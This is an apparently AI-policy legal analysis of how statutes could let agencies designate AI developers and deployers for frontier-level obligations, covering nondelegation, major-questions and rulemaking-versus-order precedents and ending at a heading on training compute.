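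The leading modern case is the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone carriers must pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress set no numerical maximum but told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect a "sufficient" amount. For the first quarter of 2022, the FCC set the charge at 25.2 percent of carriers' projected revenue. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, asked whether Congress had made clear both the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority. She concluded that it had, because "sufficient" sets a maximum as well as a minimum, and the FCC may subsidise only services that are essential, affordable and already in wide use.

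The statute also describes the subsidised services as an "evolving level" that the FCC must update as technology advances. The challengers thought this let the FCC redefine its own task. Kagan answered that the services could change because the criteria for choosing them stayed fixed. The same reasoning would let an AI agency change the list of covered companies if the legislature had fixed the criteria for choosing them.

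The D.C. Circuit's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025) is a closer parallel to designation, because the statute left open how an agency should treat one company compared with another. Congress had ordered an 85 percent cut in a group of refrigerants by 2036 and told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to hand out a shrinking pool of allowances, but did not say how to divide them. The EPA divided them by past market share. Choice Refrigerants, a small company, argued that Congress had given the EPA no guidance. The court found guidance in the statute's history, because Congress had modelled the scheme on earlier programmes for other refrigerants, in which the EPA had also used market share.

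On June 22, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal and gave no reasons (Clark, 2026, *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority*). The refusal leaves the ruling in place but does not mean that the justices agree with it. Still, few observers expect a stricter test soon. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, suggests that the justices have lost interest in reviving the doctrine because they now limit agencies in other ways, by no longer deferring to an agency's reading of a statute and by demanding clear authority for major policies.

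Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority in *Consumers' Research*, but SCOTUSblog reported that he might take a different view of a delegation to an independent agency, meaning one whose leaders the President cannot freely dismiss. That could have been a problem for H.R. 8094, which would let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) change the bill's coverage numbers. It is less of one since the Court struck down most of the protections for such agencies in June 2026 (Totenberg, 2026, *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure*).

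### How vague is "comparable"?

Taken alone, "comparable" is no vaguer than other words the Court has accepted. Congress has told agencies to license broadcasters in the "public interest", to set "just and reasonable" gas prices and to choose air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". The model clause at least refers to a known group of companies and, unlike the oil statute, requires a finding before the agency acts.

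But the Court read each of those phrases together with the rest of its statute and found the necessary content there. An earlier post on Notice & Comment identifies this use of context as one of two ideas that lower courts may now develop. The other is proportionality, which requires Congress to give more guidance when it grants wider power.

Statutory context helps the agency with Firm A, which distilled a strong model below the compute threshold. If Congress put the clause into a statute like SB 53, the agency could tell from the definition of catastrophic risk which harms to look for. Even if Congress left out the words that limit the definition to frontier models, a judge could see what the agency was comparing.

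Firm B, which screens 30 million job applicants a year, is a much harder case. No frontier statute measures the risk that frontier developers present to civil rights, so the agency has nothing to compare Firm B with. One official might count the people affected and conclude that Firm B is riskier than most laboratories, while another might compare the worst single outcomes and conclude that it hardly matters. Choice Refrigerants (2026) made a similar argument in its reply brief to the Supreme Court, pointing out that the parties defending the refrigerant law could not agree on what principle limited the EPA. The argument would be stronger against the model clause, because there is no earlier AI programme to settle the disagreement.

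The phrase "the economy" raises the problem of proportionality. The Court has said that power over the entire national economy calls for more guidance than a narrow technical task such as defining a country grain elevator. In the refrigerant case, the D.C. Circuit stressed that Congress had confined the EPA to one subject in one industry. The model clause would let an agency act in any industry that uses AI.

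A court would probably read the clause narrowly rather than strike it down. Judges try to read a statute so that it is constitutional, and they interpret broad words in light of the statute's purposes. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), which Kagan's opinion cites, the Supreme Court held that a power regulator's duty to serve the "public interest" did not let it ban hiring discrimination by utilities, because the phrase referred to the aims of the energy statutes, such as a plentiful supply at fair prices. A judge could use the same reasoning to uphold the model clause in a law about catastrophic risk but hold that it does not cover Firm B. The words "civil rights" would count against that reading, and would count more if the statute also defined the civil-rights harm and listed preventing it among the law's purposes.

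In 2001 the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot make an unlawful delegation lawful by promising to use only part of the power. A policy statement on how the agency will read "comparable" therefore could not replace guidance in the statute.

### Who decides what the clause means

Until 2024, a federal court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that rule, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts must now use their independent judgment about what a federal statute means, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains. If Firm A argues that "comparable" means "about equal" and the agency argues that it means "of the same general kind", the judge will choose the better reading.

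*Loper Bright* allows statutes to leave a choice to an agency deliberately. The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* quotes the key passage, under which a statute may "expressly delegate" the definition of a term to an agency, or use a word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" that "leaves agencies with flexibility". The court must then check that the delegation is constitutional, determine its boundaries, and ensure that the agency reasoned properly within them.

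It is doubtful that the model clause qualifies. The agency must "find" that a risk is comparable, which lets it decide the facts but does not clearly let it decide what "comparable" means. An agency would argue that the word is as flexible as "reasonable", while a company would reply that it is an ordinary English word that judges can interpret without the agency's help.

A drafter could end that dispute by writing "comparable, as the agency defines that term by rule". The agency would then have more room under *Loper Bright*, but the statute would be harder to defend against a nondelegation challenge, because Congress would have let the agency set its own limits. H.R. 8094 already has this weakness. The FTC could change the compute number "as the Commission considers appropriate", which is one of *Loper Bright*'s examples of flexible wording, but little in the updating clause indicates which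 number would be too low. A statute can let the agency define the term and still guide it by listing what any definition must include.

### When a designation is a major question

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that makes a rule with very large economic or political effects must show that Congress clearly authorised the rule, and a plausible reading of a general phrase is not enough.

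*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) is the standard example. The EPA could set emission limits for existing power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction", and it had decided that the best system included moving electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that Congress had not clearly authorized the EPA to make that decision. The Court reasoned that the agency had claimed a transformative new power under a little-used part of an old statute, and that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass similar schemes.

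The doctrine is most dangerous to an agency that has no designation clause. If the FTC tried to impose safety frameworks and audits on AI developers under its old power over "unfair or deceptive" practices, it would be in much the same position as the EPA. Under the model clause, an agency that designated Firm A's class could point to words that name the power, the type of company and the harm.

A very broad class might still be a problem. If the agency designated every employer that uses AI to screen applicants, and 50,000 employers each spent $100,000 a year on compliance, the total would be $5 billion a year. The costs in *West Virginia* were also in the billions. A judge might well doubt that Congress meant a clause in a frontier AI law to affect so many ordinary businesses.

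The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) shows how far the justices disagree about the major questions doctrine. The government argued that a 1977 emergency law allowing the President to "regulate" importation also allowed him to impose tariffs on any country, at any rate, for any length of time. Six justices held that it did not. Of the six, only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the doctrine, while Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) describes the majority as sharply fractured. The three dissenters also support the doctrine. They had all joined the majority in *West Virginia*, and in the tariff case they argued for a foreign affairs exception, which would not help a domestic AI regulator.

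Roberts's opinion helps drafters because he reviewed the tariff powers that Congress had granted clearly. Those statutes use the word "duty" and cap the rate, at 15 percent in one case and 50 percent in others. Some also limit how long a tariff can last, in one case to 150 days, and several require an official investigation and public hearings first. Only three justices joined this part of the opinion, but a designation clause with similar limits and plain wording should also satisfy the three who used ordinary interpretation.

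### Drafting cures

**Listed factors** help most because they bear directly on whether the statute gives the agency enough guidance. They should be conditions, not just topics for the agency to consider. In *Consumers' Research*, the statute directed the FCC to "consider" whether a service was essential and widely used. The dissent read this as a weak duty to think about the criteria, while the majority read the criteria as mandatory. A drafter can avoid that argument by writing that the agency "may designate a class only if it finds" each listed fact, and stating which frontier developers provide the baseline.

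**A cap on the number of companies** the agency may designate limits the economic effect, which helps with the major questions doctrine, but it doesn't tell the agency how to choose them. Kagan gave the example of an imaginary statute that let the FCC collect any amount up to $5 trillion, which would have a limit but give no real guidance. A cap can even create a new gap in the statute. If 60 companies meet the test and the agency can designate only 20, it has to choose among them, much as the EPA had to divide a fixed pool of allowances. The statute should therefore include a rule for ranking companies, such as designating those that pose the greatest risks first.

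A sunset can end each designation after, say, three years unless the agency repeats its finding, or it can end the power itself unless the legislature renews it. Neither version helps the agency decide whom to designate, so a sunset cannot make up for a clause that gives the agency no principle to follow. It does narrow the power, and some state courts give that a lot of weight. In 2020 the Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that the governor had used for pandemic orders. The majority held that, under Michigan's constitution, the words "reasonable" and "necessary" gave too little guidance for a power so broad and with no time limit. A court that agreed might also find that "comparable" gives too little guidance.

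An agency can take advice from **outside experts** but must make the decision itself. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), *Consumers' Research* confirms that a private body's recommendation is acceptable if it has no effect until the agency approves it. An AI agency could therefore ask a private laboratory to test models and suggest which developers to designate. A rule that automatically covered any developer whose model passed a certain score would be risky if the laboratory could change that score. Courts still strike down delegations to private bodies. In June 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled against a law that let a private corporation enforce horse racing rules (Bloomberg Law, *Federal Horseracing Law Ruled Unconstitutional by Fifth Circuit*, 2026).

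### Why Congress cannot simply keep a veto

Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a statute cannot let the House or Senate alone cancel a designation, though that power might make members of Congress more willing to accept a broad clause. Immigration officials had allowed Jagdish Chadha to stay in the United States, and the House used a statutory veto to reverse the decision. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the President.

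Congress can lawfully get some of the same control. It can require the agency to report a designation and wait several months before it takes effect, so that both chambers have time to pass a joint resolution against it, which the President may sign or veto. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, under which a new definition has no effect without congressional approval, is also compatible with *Chadha* if Congress approves the definition by passing a law. Some states allow their legislatures more control. New Jersey's constitution, for example, lets the legislature cancel an agency rule by a resolution of both houses, without the governor's signature.

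An invalid veto could leave Congress worse off than no veto, because legislators might vote for a broad designation clause expecting to control it, only for a court to strike down the veto and leave the clause in force. In *Chadha*, the Court removed the veto and left the officials' power in place. The D.C. Circuit restated the general test in the refrigerant case. Under that test, the rest of a statute normally survives if it can operate on its own, unless it is evident that the legislature would not have passed it without the invalid part. Legislators can prevent this outcome by providing that the designation power ends if a court strikes down the veto.

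### Could New York's regulator reach Firm B?

Section 1429 of New York's RAISE Act gives the new office in the Department of Financial Services only a general power to adopt rules for implementing the act. The legislature has not enacted a designation clause. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the office's authority broad and contrasts it with California's law. If the office used this authority to make any company that screens more than a million job applicants a year with a frontier model publish a risk framework and report incidents, Firm B would have frontier-level obligations.

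The office could rely on a few phrases in the act. Section 1429 lets it consider further reporting requirements and does not state who must report. Section 1425 applies the act to frontier models "operating in whole or in part" in New York, and Firm B operates one there. The most helpful phrase for the office is in section 1428, where the penalties for failing to file a disclosure statement apply to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a term the act does not define.

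These points give the office little support. Section 1425 limits the act to models with a connection to New York and does not extend it to anyone else. Section 1428 requires a statement only from large frontier developers, and its penalty is for failing to file that statement. Firm B has trained no model, and Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that companies that only use, license or host other companies' models are not frontier developers. The findings at the start of the text published by the New York State Senate call for disclosures "by frontier developers". The act also directs the office to recommend changes to the legislature, which suggests that lawmakers meant to decide on changes of scope themselves. Even if the rule were valid, the attorney general could not seek the act's million-dollar penalties from Firm B, because those apply only to large frontier developers.

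*Loper Bright* does not bind New York courts when they interpret state law. They sometimes defer to an agency on technical matters, but they owe it little deference when the only dispute is what a statute means, as it is here. The office would probably lose at this stage.

If a court did find room in the text, it would turn to *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the main New York case on agencies that make policy under general powers. The state's Public Health Council had broad authority over matters affecting public health. It used that authority to ban smoking in many indoor public places, with exemptions for bars, convention centres and small restaurants. The Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, struck down the ban because of four circumstances taken together:

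- the council had balanced health against business interests without guidance from the legislature;
- it had written a whole scheme from scratch, where an agency should be filling in details;
- legislators had considered some 40 bills on the subject and failed to agree;
- the council had not needed any special expertise in health to write the rules.

A rule for Firm B has most of the same features. The office would have to weigh applicants' rights against employers' costs and decide how many applicants make a company large enough to regulate, with nothing in the act to guide it. The act has no provisions on hiring or discrimination, so the office would be starting from scratch. For evidence of legislative disagreement, a court would look at bills on automated hiring that the legislature had considered and not passed. It would also notice that lawmakers had settled the RAISE Act's scope carefully,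 rewriting the definitions after Governor Hochul objected to the original version's "broad compliance obligations". Expertise is the office's best argument, though not a strong one. The department issued guidance in 2024 on discrimination in insurers' use of AI, but it does not regulate hiring.

Later decisions treat the four circumstances as guides, not a checklist, so showing that the agency used its expertise would not be enough to save the rule. In 2014 the Court of Appeals struck down New York City's 16-ounce limit on sugary drink servings because the city's Board of Health had itself chosen between competing policy goals. In 2018 the court upheld the board's flu vaccination requirement for children in city-regulated day care, a subject on which legislators had given the board a specific role.

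Another 2018 decision, *LeadingAge New York v. Shah*, is more directly useful. The state's health department had limited executive pay at health providers that received state money. The court upheld a limit on how much state money a provider could spend on an executive's pay, because the department was responsible for making sure that money was spent on health care. It struck down a second limit that counted pay from every source, because the department was pursuing its own view of executive pay. Requiring frontier developers to report more about catastrophic risk would be like the first limit, while a rule about bias in Firm B's hiring software would be like the second.

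The Department of Financial Services won a case of this type in 2022, when the Court of Appeals upheld its rule that sellers of life insurance and annuities must act in the customer's best interest. But the department licenses those sellers and was using its powers under insurance law, so the decision is a better precedent for regulating Firm C, which uses its own model to make loans. If Firm C needs a licence from the department to lend in New York, the department may be able to regulate its use of AI in lending without relying on the RAISE Act.

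For Firm B, the office would need new legislation, which it can propose in its yearly reports. If the legislature passed a designation clause, *Boreali* would be much less of an obstacle, because the office would no longer rely on a general power. New York courts would still require "reasonable safeguards and standards", the test from *Levine v. Whalen* (1976). The clause would be much safer if it defined the civil-rights harm that the office had to find.

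## Designating a class by rule or a company by order

A legislature that gives an agency clear power to designate companies must also decide whether the agency does so by rule or by order. A rule covers every company with certain features, including companies that do not exist yet, while an order covers one named company. The choice affects whether a company gets a hearing, how long designation takes, how the company can later have its designation removed, and how much a court or Congress can undo.

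The model clause allows designation only by rule. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress let one new financial regulator designate a class by rule or a company by order, and let another designate companies one at a time. Their experience is a good guide to how each form works.

### Rules, orders and the right to a hearing

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) sets the basic procedures for federal agencies. Section 551, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, defines a rule as an agency statement of "general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. It defines an order as an agency's final decision in any matter other than rulemaking, and adjudication as the process of reaching an order.

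"Any developer that distils a model using more than 10^25 operations must publish a safety framework" is a rule. "Firm A must publish a safety framework, because government tests found that its model can plan a cyberattack" would normally be an order. An order can be based on what a company has already done, while a rule governs what companies do in future. The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947) that an agency with the power to issue both rules and orders can usually choose which to use.

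The Constitution limits that choice because the government may not take property without due process of law. Two cases about taxes in Denver show when due process includes a hearing. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had paved a street and charged the cost to the owners of adjoining land, with a separate amount for each lot. Owners had 30 days to object in writing. A group of them did, complaining among other things that the charges did not match the benefit to each lot, but the city council met without telling them and approved the charges. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the owners had a right not only to file written objections but also to support them with argument, "however brief", and if necessary with proof, "however informal".

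Seven years later, in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization*, the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result. Colorado had raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40 percent without hearing from any owner. Justice Holmes wrote that when a rule applies to more than a few people, it is impractical to give each of them a direct voice. They are protected instead by their power, "immediate or remote, over those who make the rule". He distinguished the paving case because it concerned a small number of people, "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds".

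Holmes's argument is weaker for a modern agency because voters do not elect its officials. Public comment on proposed rules partly makes up for this. Courts have kept the distinction, though they now look less at how many people a decision affects than at the kind of fact in dispute.

An agency could therefore cover every company that screens more than 10 million job applicants a year, and it would not have to give a hearing to Firm B, which screens 30 million with a licensed frontier model. But if Firm B claimed that it screened only 9 million people last year, the dispute would be about Firm B alone, and the company would need some opportunity to prove its claim. The rule should include a short procedure for such disputes.

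### A class with one member

Suppose the agency writes a rule for "developers that distil a model using between 2×10^25 and 4×10^25 operations and earn less than $100 million a year", and only Firm A fits. Firm A would say the agency had issued an order and called it a rule to avoid a hearing.

The APA does not settle this in Firm A's favour, because a rule may have "particular applicability". Congress expected some rules to concern a single company. For example, the definitions in *5 USC 601* exempt certain rules of this kind, such as those setting one company's rates, from the requirement to study effects on small businesses. California and New York, however, define the rules that must go through their rulemaking procedures as those that apply generally, so an agency there would find it harder to defend a rule that names one company.

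The due process question depends on why the class has one member. In *Anaconda Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court considered a proposed limit on sulphur emissions in one Montana county, where a single company's smelter was the only significant source. The court did not require a trial-type hearing, because the limit was a matter of general policy that also affected the county's residents. An AI agency could make the same argument if it had studied distillation in general, found that models above a certain size can pose frontier-level risks, and then discovered that only Firm A had built one so far.

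The agency's position would be much weaker if it had started by testing Firm A's model and then drawn the class around the company. The upper limit of 4×10^25 operations in the example would look suspicious, since a distilled model that took more compute would hardly be safer. A judge would also look at whether other companies could enter the class. Newcomers could enter a class of developers that distil models above 10^25 operations, but not one limited to developers that released such a model before December 1, 2026, which would come close to naming Firm A.

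An open class also fits the model clause better, because the clause requires a "class" and a description that only one company can ever meet hardly defines one. Even with an open class, the agency would be wise to offer Firm A a hearing. *Londoner* requires little more than notice and a chance to argue and present evidence. A hearing would take a few weeks, and without one the agency could lose the whole rule in court.

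### From proposal to removal

A federal rule might designate companies that use a frontier model to screen more than 10 million job applicants a year. The agency writing it would first publish a proposal that cites its legal authority and sets out the rule's text. In practice, White House officials see the draft before the public does.

The agency must also **disclose the data** behind the proposal. Federal appeals courts have required this since the 1970s, reasoning that nobody can usefully comment on a study they have not seen. Disclosing figures on how many applicants each company screens would be easy. Disclosure would be harder for a rule aimed at Firm A, because a full report on how a model helped testers plan a cyberattack might also help an attacker. The agency could publish its methods and scores and withhold the dangerous details, but it could then rely only on what it had published.

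Anyone may then **comment**. The APA sets no minimum comment period. An executive order recommends at least 60 days in most cases. However, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces consumer finance law, allowed 30 days for a proposal about its own designation power, *Legal Standard Applicable to Supervisory Designation Proceedings* (2025).

The agency has to **respond** to the significant points in the comments. The Bureau received only eight comments when it asked whether to keep designation orders secret, but it answered them in some detail in its final rule, CFPB's *Procedures for Supervisory Designation Proceedings* (2025). Two banking associations, for instance, had suggested publishing only the names of designated companies. The Bureau replied that this might harm the companies' reputations more than publishing its reasons would, because the public would have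 to guess at the reasons. The agency may change its proposal in response to comments, but not so much that companies had no fair warning of the final rule. If it proposed a threshold of 10 million applicants and adopted one of 1 million, companies between the two thresholds would have a good case against the rule.

In the **cost analysis**, the agency estimates the rule's costs and benefits. The Bureau's 2025 proposal used simple arithmetic. It assumed that a supervisory examination takes ten weeks, including preparation, and occupies one compliance officer full time and a lawyer for a tenth of the time. At average wages, that comes to about $19,000, or $27,000 with employee benefits. An AI agency would have trouble producing comparable figures for safety frameworks and audits at companies that have never had them. It would also need to describe benefits that are hard to price, such as fewer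 wrongful rejections.

The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews any "significant" rule, which includes any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million a year or to raise novel legal or policy issues. A designation rule would almost certainly qualify. The Bureau's proposal did, although the Bureau expected it to prevent little more than one examination a year. The office reviews a rule before it is proposed and again before it is final, normally taking up to 90 days each time. Under an executive order of January 2025, agencies must also identify ten existing rules to repeal for each new one, with exceptions for matters such as national security. A rule about Firm A might fall under that exception, but a rule about hiring software probably would not.

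A rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days if it is "major". Major rules include those with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. If 150 employers and screening companies each spent $800,000 a year on compliance, the total would be $120 million and the rule would be major. Under the FRONTIER Act, in the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, all regulations would follow the same APA procedure, with the longer 180-day wait for new coverage thresholds.

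Companies can usually sue as soon as the rule is final, and what the agency must prove depends on the standard of review. A judge who finds the rule unlawful can set it aside for the whole class. Companies generally have six years to sue a federal agency, but the Supreme Court held in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) that this period begins when the rule first injures the company suing. A company that started screening applicants in 2034 could therefore challenge a rule made in 2027.

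Congress can also cancel a rule by joint resolution under the Congressional Review Act, and the agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law allows it. In 2025 Congress canceled a rule that let the CFPB supervise the largest payment apps (Federal Register, 2025). An order against one company avoids this risk because the Act covers only rules.

**Removal** can happen when a company falls below the threshold or successfully petitions the agency to change or repeal the rule. Repeal normally requires another round of notice and comment, which protects a rule from sudden reversal but also makes a repeal hard to undo. Jonathan Pompan, a lawyer quoted in American Banker's *CFPB's deregulatory agenda aims to rewrite Biden-era rules*, points out that an administration wanting to restore a repealed rule would have to build a new record and might face lawsuits.

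### The CFPB: larger companies by rule, risky ones by order

The CFPB can supervise some nonbank finance companies, which means it can examine their records and require reports. The U.S. Code's *Supervision of nondepository covered persons* (2024) puts some businesses, including mortgage lenders, under supervision whatever their size. In other markets, the CFPB can supervise any "larger participant", a term it defines by rule. It can also supervise a single company by order if it has reasonable cause to determine that the company's conduct poses "risks to consumers".

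To designate larger participants, the Bureau chooses a market and a measure of size. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB proposes to narrow risk based supervision* describes this as a way for the Bureau to give itself authority over a category of companies. According to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Rolling Back Auto Loan, Credit Reporting Supervision*, a threshold of 1 million international money transfers a year covers about 28 companies. The Bureau has considered raising it to 50 million, which would leave four companies with about 61 percent of payments. In car finance, a threshold of 10,000 loans covers 63 companies, and raising it to more than 1 million would leave five. A regulator can therefore release most of a designated class by raising the threshold, without repealing the rule.

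Under the Bureau's rules, a company whose business shrinks remains a larger participant until two years after the start of the tax year in which it last met the test. This prevents companies from moving in and out of supervision and gives them less reason to cut volume for a few months to avoid an examination. An AI rule based on the yearly number of applicants or customers could include the same provision.

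The order route starts with a complaint or other information about a particular company. A Bureau official sends the company a notice explaining why there may be reasonable cause to supervise it. The company can reply in writing, and the official can answer. The company can then argue its case by telephone, on video or in person. A second official makes a recommendation to the Director, who decides. At any point, the company can consent to supervision instead of contesting it. If it loses, it can petition for release after two years, and once a year after that.

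This procedure easily meets the standard in *Londoner*, but the Bureau has rarely used it. In 2025, the Bureau estimated that about 154,430 companies worked in the relevant industries. It had supervised fewer than 20 of them this way. Most companies that received a notice consented.

In 2025 the Bureau changed its view of what those consents meant. Under rules adopted from 2022, the Director could publish an order against a company that had contested designation, but there was no order to publish if the company consented. The Bureau's leaders in 2025 argued that companies with good defences might consent to avoid the publicity. Their final rule made the orders confidential again from October 27, 2025. Consumer groups objected that the public could no longer judge whether the Bureau was doing its job.

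Frontier-level obligations include publishing a safety framework, so everyone would soon know which companies were designated. An AI agency therefore could not remove the pressure on companies to consent by keeping designations confidential. It could reduce that pressure by publishing a short statement of reasons for every designation, whether or not the company agreed to it.

In August 2025, the Bureau proposed a definition of "risks to consumers", a phrase as open-ended as "comparable risk". Until then, it had interpreted the phrase one order at a time. Its November 2024 order designating Google Payment Corp., which it withdrew in May 2025, had read the phrase to include even immaterial potential harms. The proposed definition would require "a high likelihood of significant harm to consumers" and a direct connection to a consumer financial product. The Bureau argued that separate orders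 might be inconsistent, that companies could not predict the next one, and that the agency might drift from the best reading of the statute.

Those are good reasons to define a designation test by rule, even when the agency will apply it by order. The "high likelihood" test is more questionable for AI. It suits common consumer harms, but it would exclude a company whose model has a 2 percent chance of helping someone cause a mass-casualty attack.

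The Bureau had not settled these matters by the middle of 2026. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB releases 2026 regulatory agenda detailing planned rulemakings* (2026) lists a final standard for August and new proposals on larger participants in four markets for September. Although the agenda came out in July, ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB releases its Fall 2025 Unified Agenda of Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026) reports that the Bureau's part was current only as of January 13. House Republicans have proposed changing the Bureau's funding and its rulemaking, supervision and enforcement powers, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Rewrite CFPB Supervision and Enforcement Rules* (2026).

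### The Financial Stability Oversight Council and MetLife

The Financial Stability Oversight Council is a group of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. It can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision and stricter standards if serious financial distress at the company, or the nature, size and connections of its business, could threaten US financial stability. The statute lists factors for the Council to consider, including the company's debts, its links with other large financial companies, its reliance on short-term funding, its importance as a source of credit, and how closely other agencies already regulate it.

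The Council's safeguards are stronger than the Bureau's. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 12, Banks and Banking*, two-thirds of the voting members, including the chair, must agree to a designation. The company receives written notice and can ask for a hearing. Once designated, it has 30 days to challenge the decision in court. The Council must review every designation at least once a year and can remove the designation if the company no longer meets the test. In an emergency, the Council can designate a company before holding the hearing.

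The Council designated four companies under this power: AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013, and the insurer MetLife in December 2014. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington set aside the company's designation.

Her main reason was that the Council had not followed its own guidance. In 2012 it had said it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. With MetLife, it assumed the company was already in distress and considered only the consequences, while denying that it had changed its approach. It had also assumed that other companies would suffer heavy losses if MetLife failed, without estimating how large they might be. Finally, it had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The statute allowed the Council to consider any other risk-related factor it thought "appropriate", and the judge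 relied on a 2015 Supreme Court decision about power-plant pollution, *Michigan v. EPA*, to hold that deciding what is appropriate requires considering cost.

The government appealed but dropped the case in 2018, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning and other judges are free to disagree. The point about costs is the most open to dispute because it depends on the wording of the statute. The point about guidance is harder to avoid because an agency that changes its approach must acknowledge and explain the change. An AI agency would repeat the Council's mistake if it promised to assess how likely Firm A's customers were to misuse the firm's model, and then considered only the worst attack they could carry out.

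The Council released the other three companies after its own reviews. The prospect of release gave GE Capital an incentive to make itself less dangerous. It sold much of its lending business and obtained its release in June 2016. The Council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, and no company has been under designation since.

The Council's guidance has changed with the administration. In 2019, it decided to address risky activities across the industry first and to designate individual companies only if that failed. It also promised to assess the likelihood of distress and to weigh costs against benefits, as Judge Collyer had required. In November 2023, it dropped all three commitments, arguing that they made the power too slow and difficult to use. In its December 2025 annual report, under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the Council turned its attention to whether financial regulation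 was holding back growth. An AI statute could prevent such swings by settling the main questions, such as whether designation must take likelihood and cost into account.

### Which form for which firm

| | CFPB: larger participants | CFPB: risky companies | Oversight Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Rule for a class | Order for one company | Decision on one company |
| Test | Size in a particular market | Conduct that poses risks to consumers | Threat to US financial stability |
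| Company's chance to respond | Comments on the rule; can dispute its membership | Written and oral response | Hearing on request |
| Ways out | Shrinking for long enough, or a new rule | Petition, or withdrawal by the Bureau | Yearly review |

An order can take longer than a rule. The Council began its detailed review of MetLife in July 2013 and took 17 months to designate it. In 2025, the Bureau changed its designation procedures by rule in just over four months from proposal to publication. But that rule was minor and drew eight comments, and a rule imposing safety audits on an industry would probably take more than a year. An order's speed depends mostly on how much evidence the agency needs and how hard the company fights.

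Firm A is the strongest case for an order because the danger comes from its particular model's abilities, which the agency could establish by testing. A quick order would also matter more here than for the other firms, since a single attack could do the damage. But if distillation becomes cheap, other developers will soon be able to do what Firm A did, and the agency would have to pursue each of them separately. The company's engineers could even leave and repeat the work under a new name. A rule would cover these newcomers from the start, but developers could stay just below a numerical threshold. If the threshold were 10^25 operations, some would train with 9×10^24. The agency could begin with an order for Firm A and then write a rule for distilled models, keeping the power to issue orders for developers that deliberately stay below the threshold.

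A rule suits Firm B much better than an order. Its risk comes from screening very large numbers of people, and its competitors create the same risk at the same scale. If the agency designated Firm B alone, employers could switch to a rival that doesn't have to pay for an audit, and applicants would be no better off. Such a rule would also rest on general facts about how often these systems make mistakes, how many people they affect, and whether existing law already deals with the problem. An order would make sense only if Firm B's system were unusually bad, and ordinary discrimination law may already be enough in that case.

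Firm C, which fine-tunes an open-weight model for lending and sells it to 400 banks, resembles the companies on the Council's list. A mistake in its model could affect hundreds of lenders at once. How serious that would be depends on facts about Firm C, such as how much the banks rely on the model and how quickly they could replace it. If no other supplier serves nearly as many banks, an individual designation with a yearly review would suit Firm C, which could have the designation lifted by making its customers less dependent on it. If five suppliers each serve hundreds of banks, the agency should use a rule with a threshold based on the number of banks served.

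The model clause would not allow the orders for Firms A and C. A legislature that wanted them could add a companion clause, written here for this analysis:

> "The agency may by order designate a named developer or deployer on the same finding, after notice and a reasonable opportunity to respond. The order expires after two years unless the agency renews the finding or adopts a rule that covers the company's class."

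The time limit would push the agency towards a rule whenever the problem turned out to be general. It would also protect a company from staying under designation just because nobody had reviewed its case. The agency would also need an emergency power like the Council's for immediate dangers, with a hearing soon afterwards, because even a short notice period might be too long if Firm A were about to publish its model's weights.

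## Criteria for choosing whom to designate

A designation rule has to define its class by something that companies and officials can check, such as training compute, revenue or the number of people a system affects. These are all imperfect proxies for risk, some better than others, and a poor choice can leave out a high-risk company or bring in thousands of harmless businesses.

The fullest official advice on this choice comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The report sorts thresholds by what they measure: the developer (its head count, for example), the cost of building the model, the model's properties, or the model's impact on the public. It recommends, as a default, matching the threshold to the purpose of the law. A law meant to spare startups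 can use head count or revenue, while one meant to prevent misuse should use test results, and one meant to limit large-scale disruption should use information about how people use the model.

They then ask when a company can know the number, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. The best proxies for harm tend to be known late. Unlike training compute, the number of users is unknown until after release, when it is too late to require care with the training data. Verification matters because companies may otherwise decide for themselves that a law does not apply to them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI law in New York, where this led to "widespread null compliance," in which companies did nothing and outsiders could not tell whether they were breaking the law or exempt.

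### Training compute

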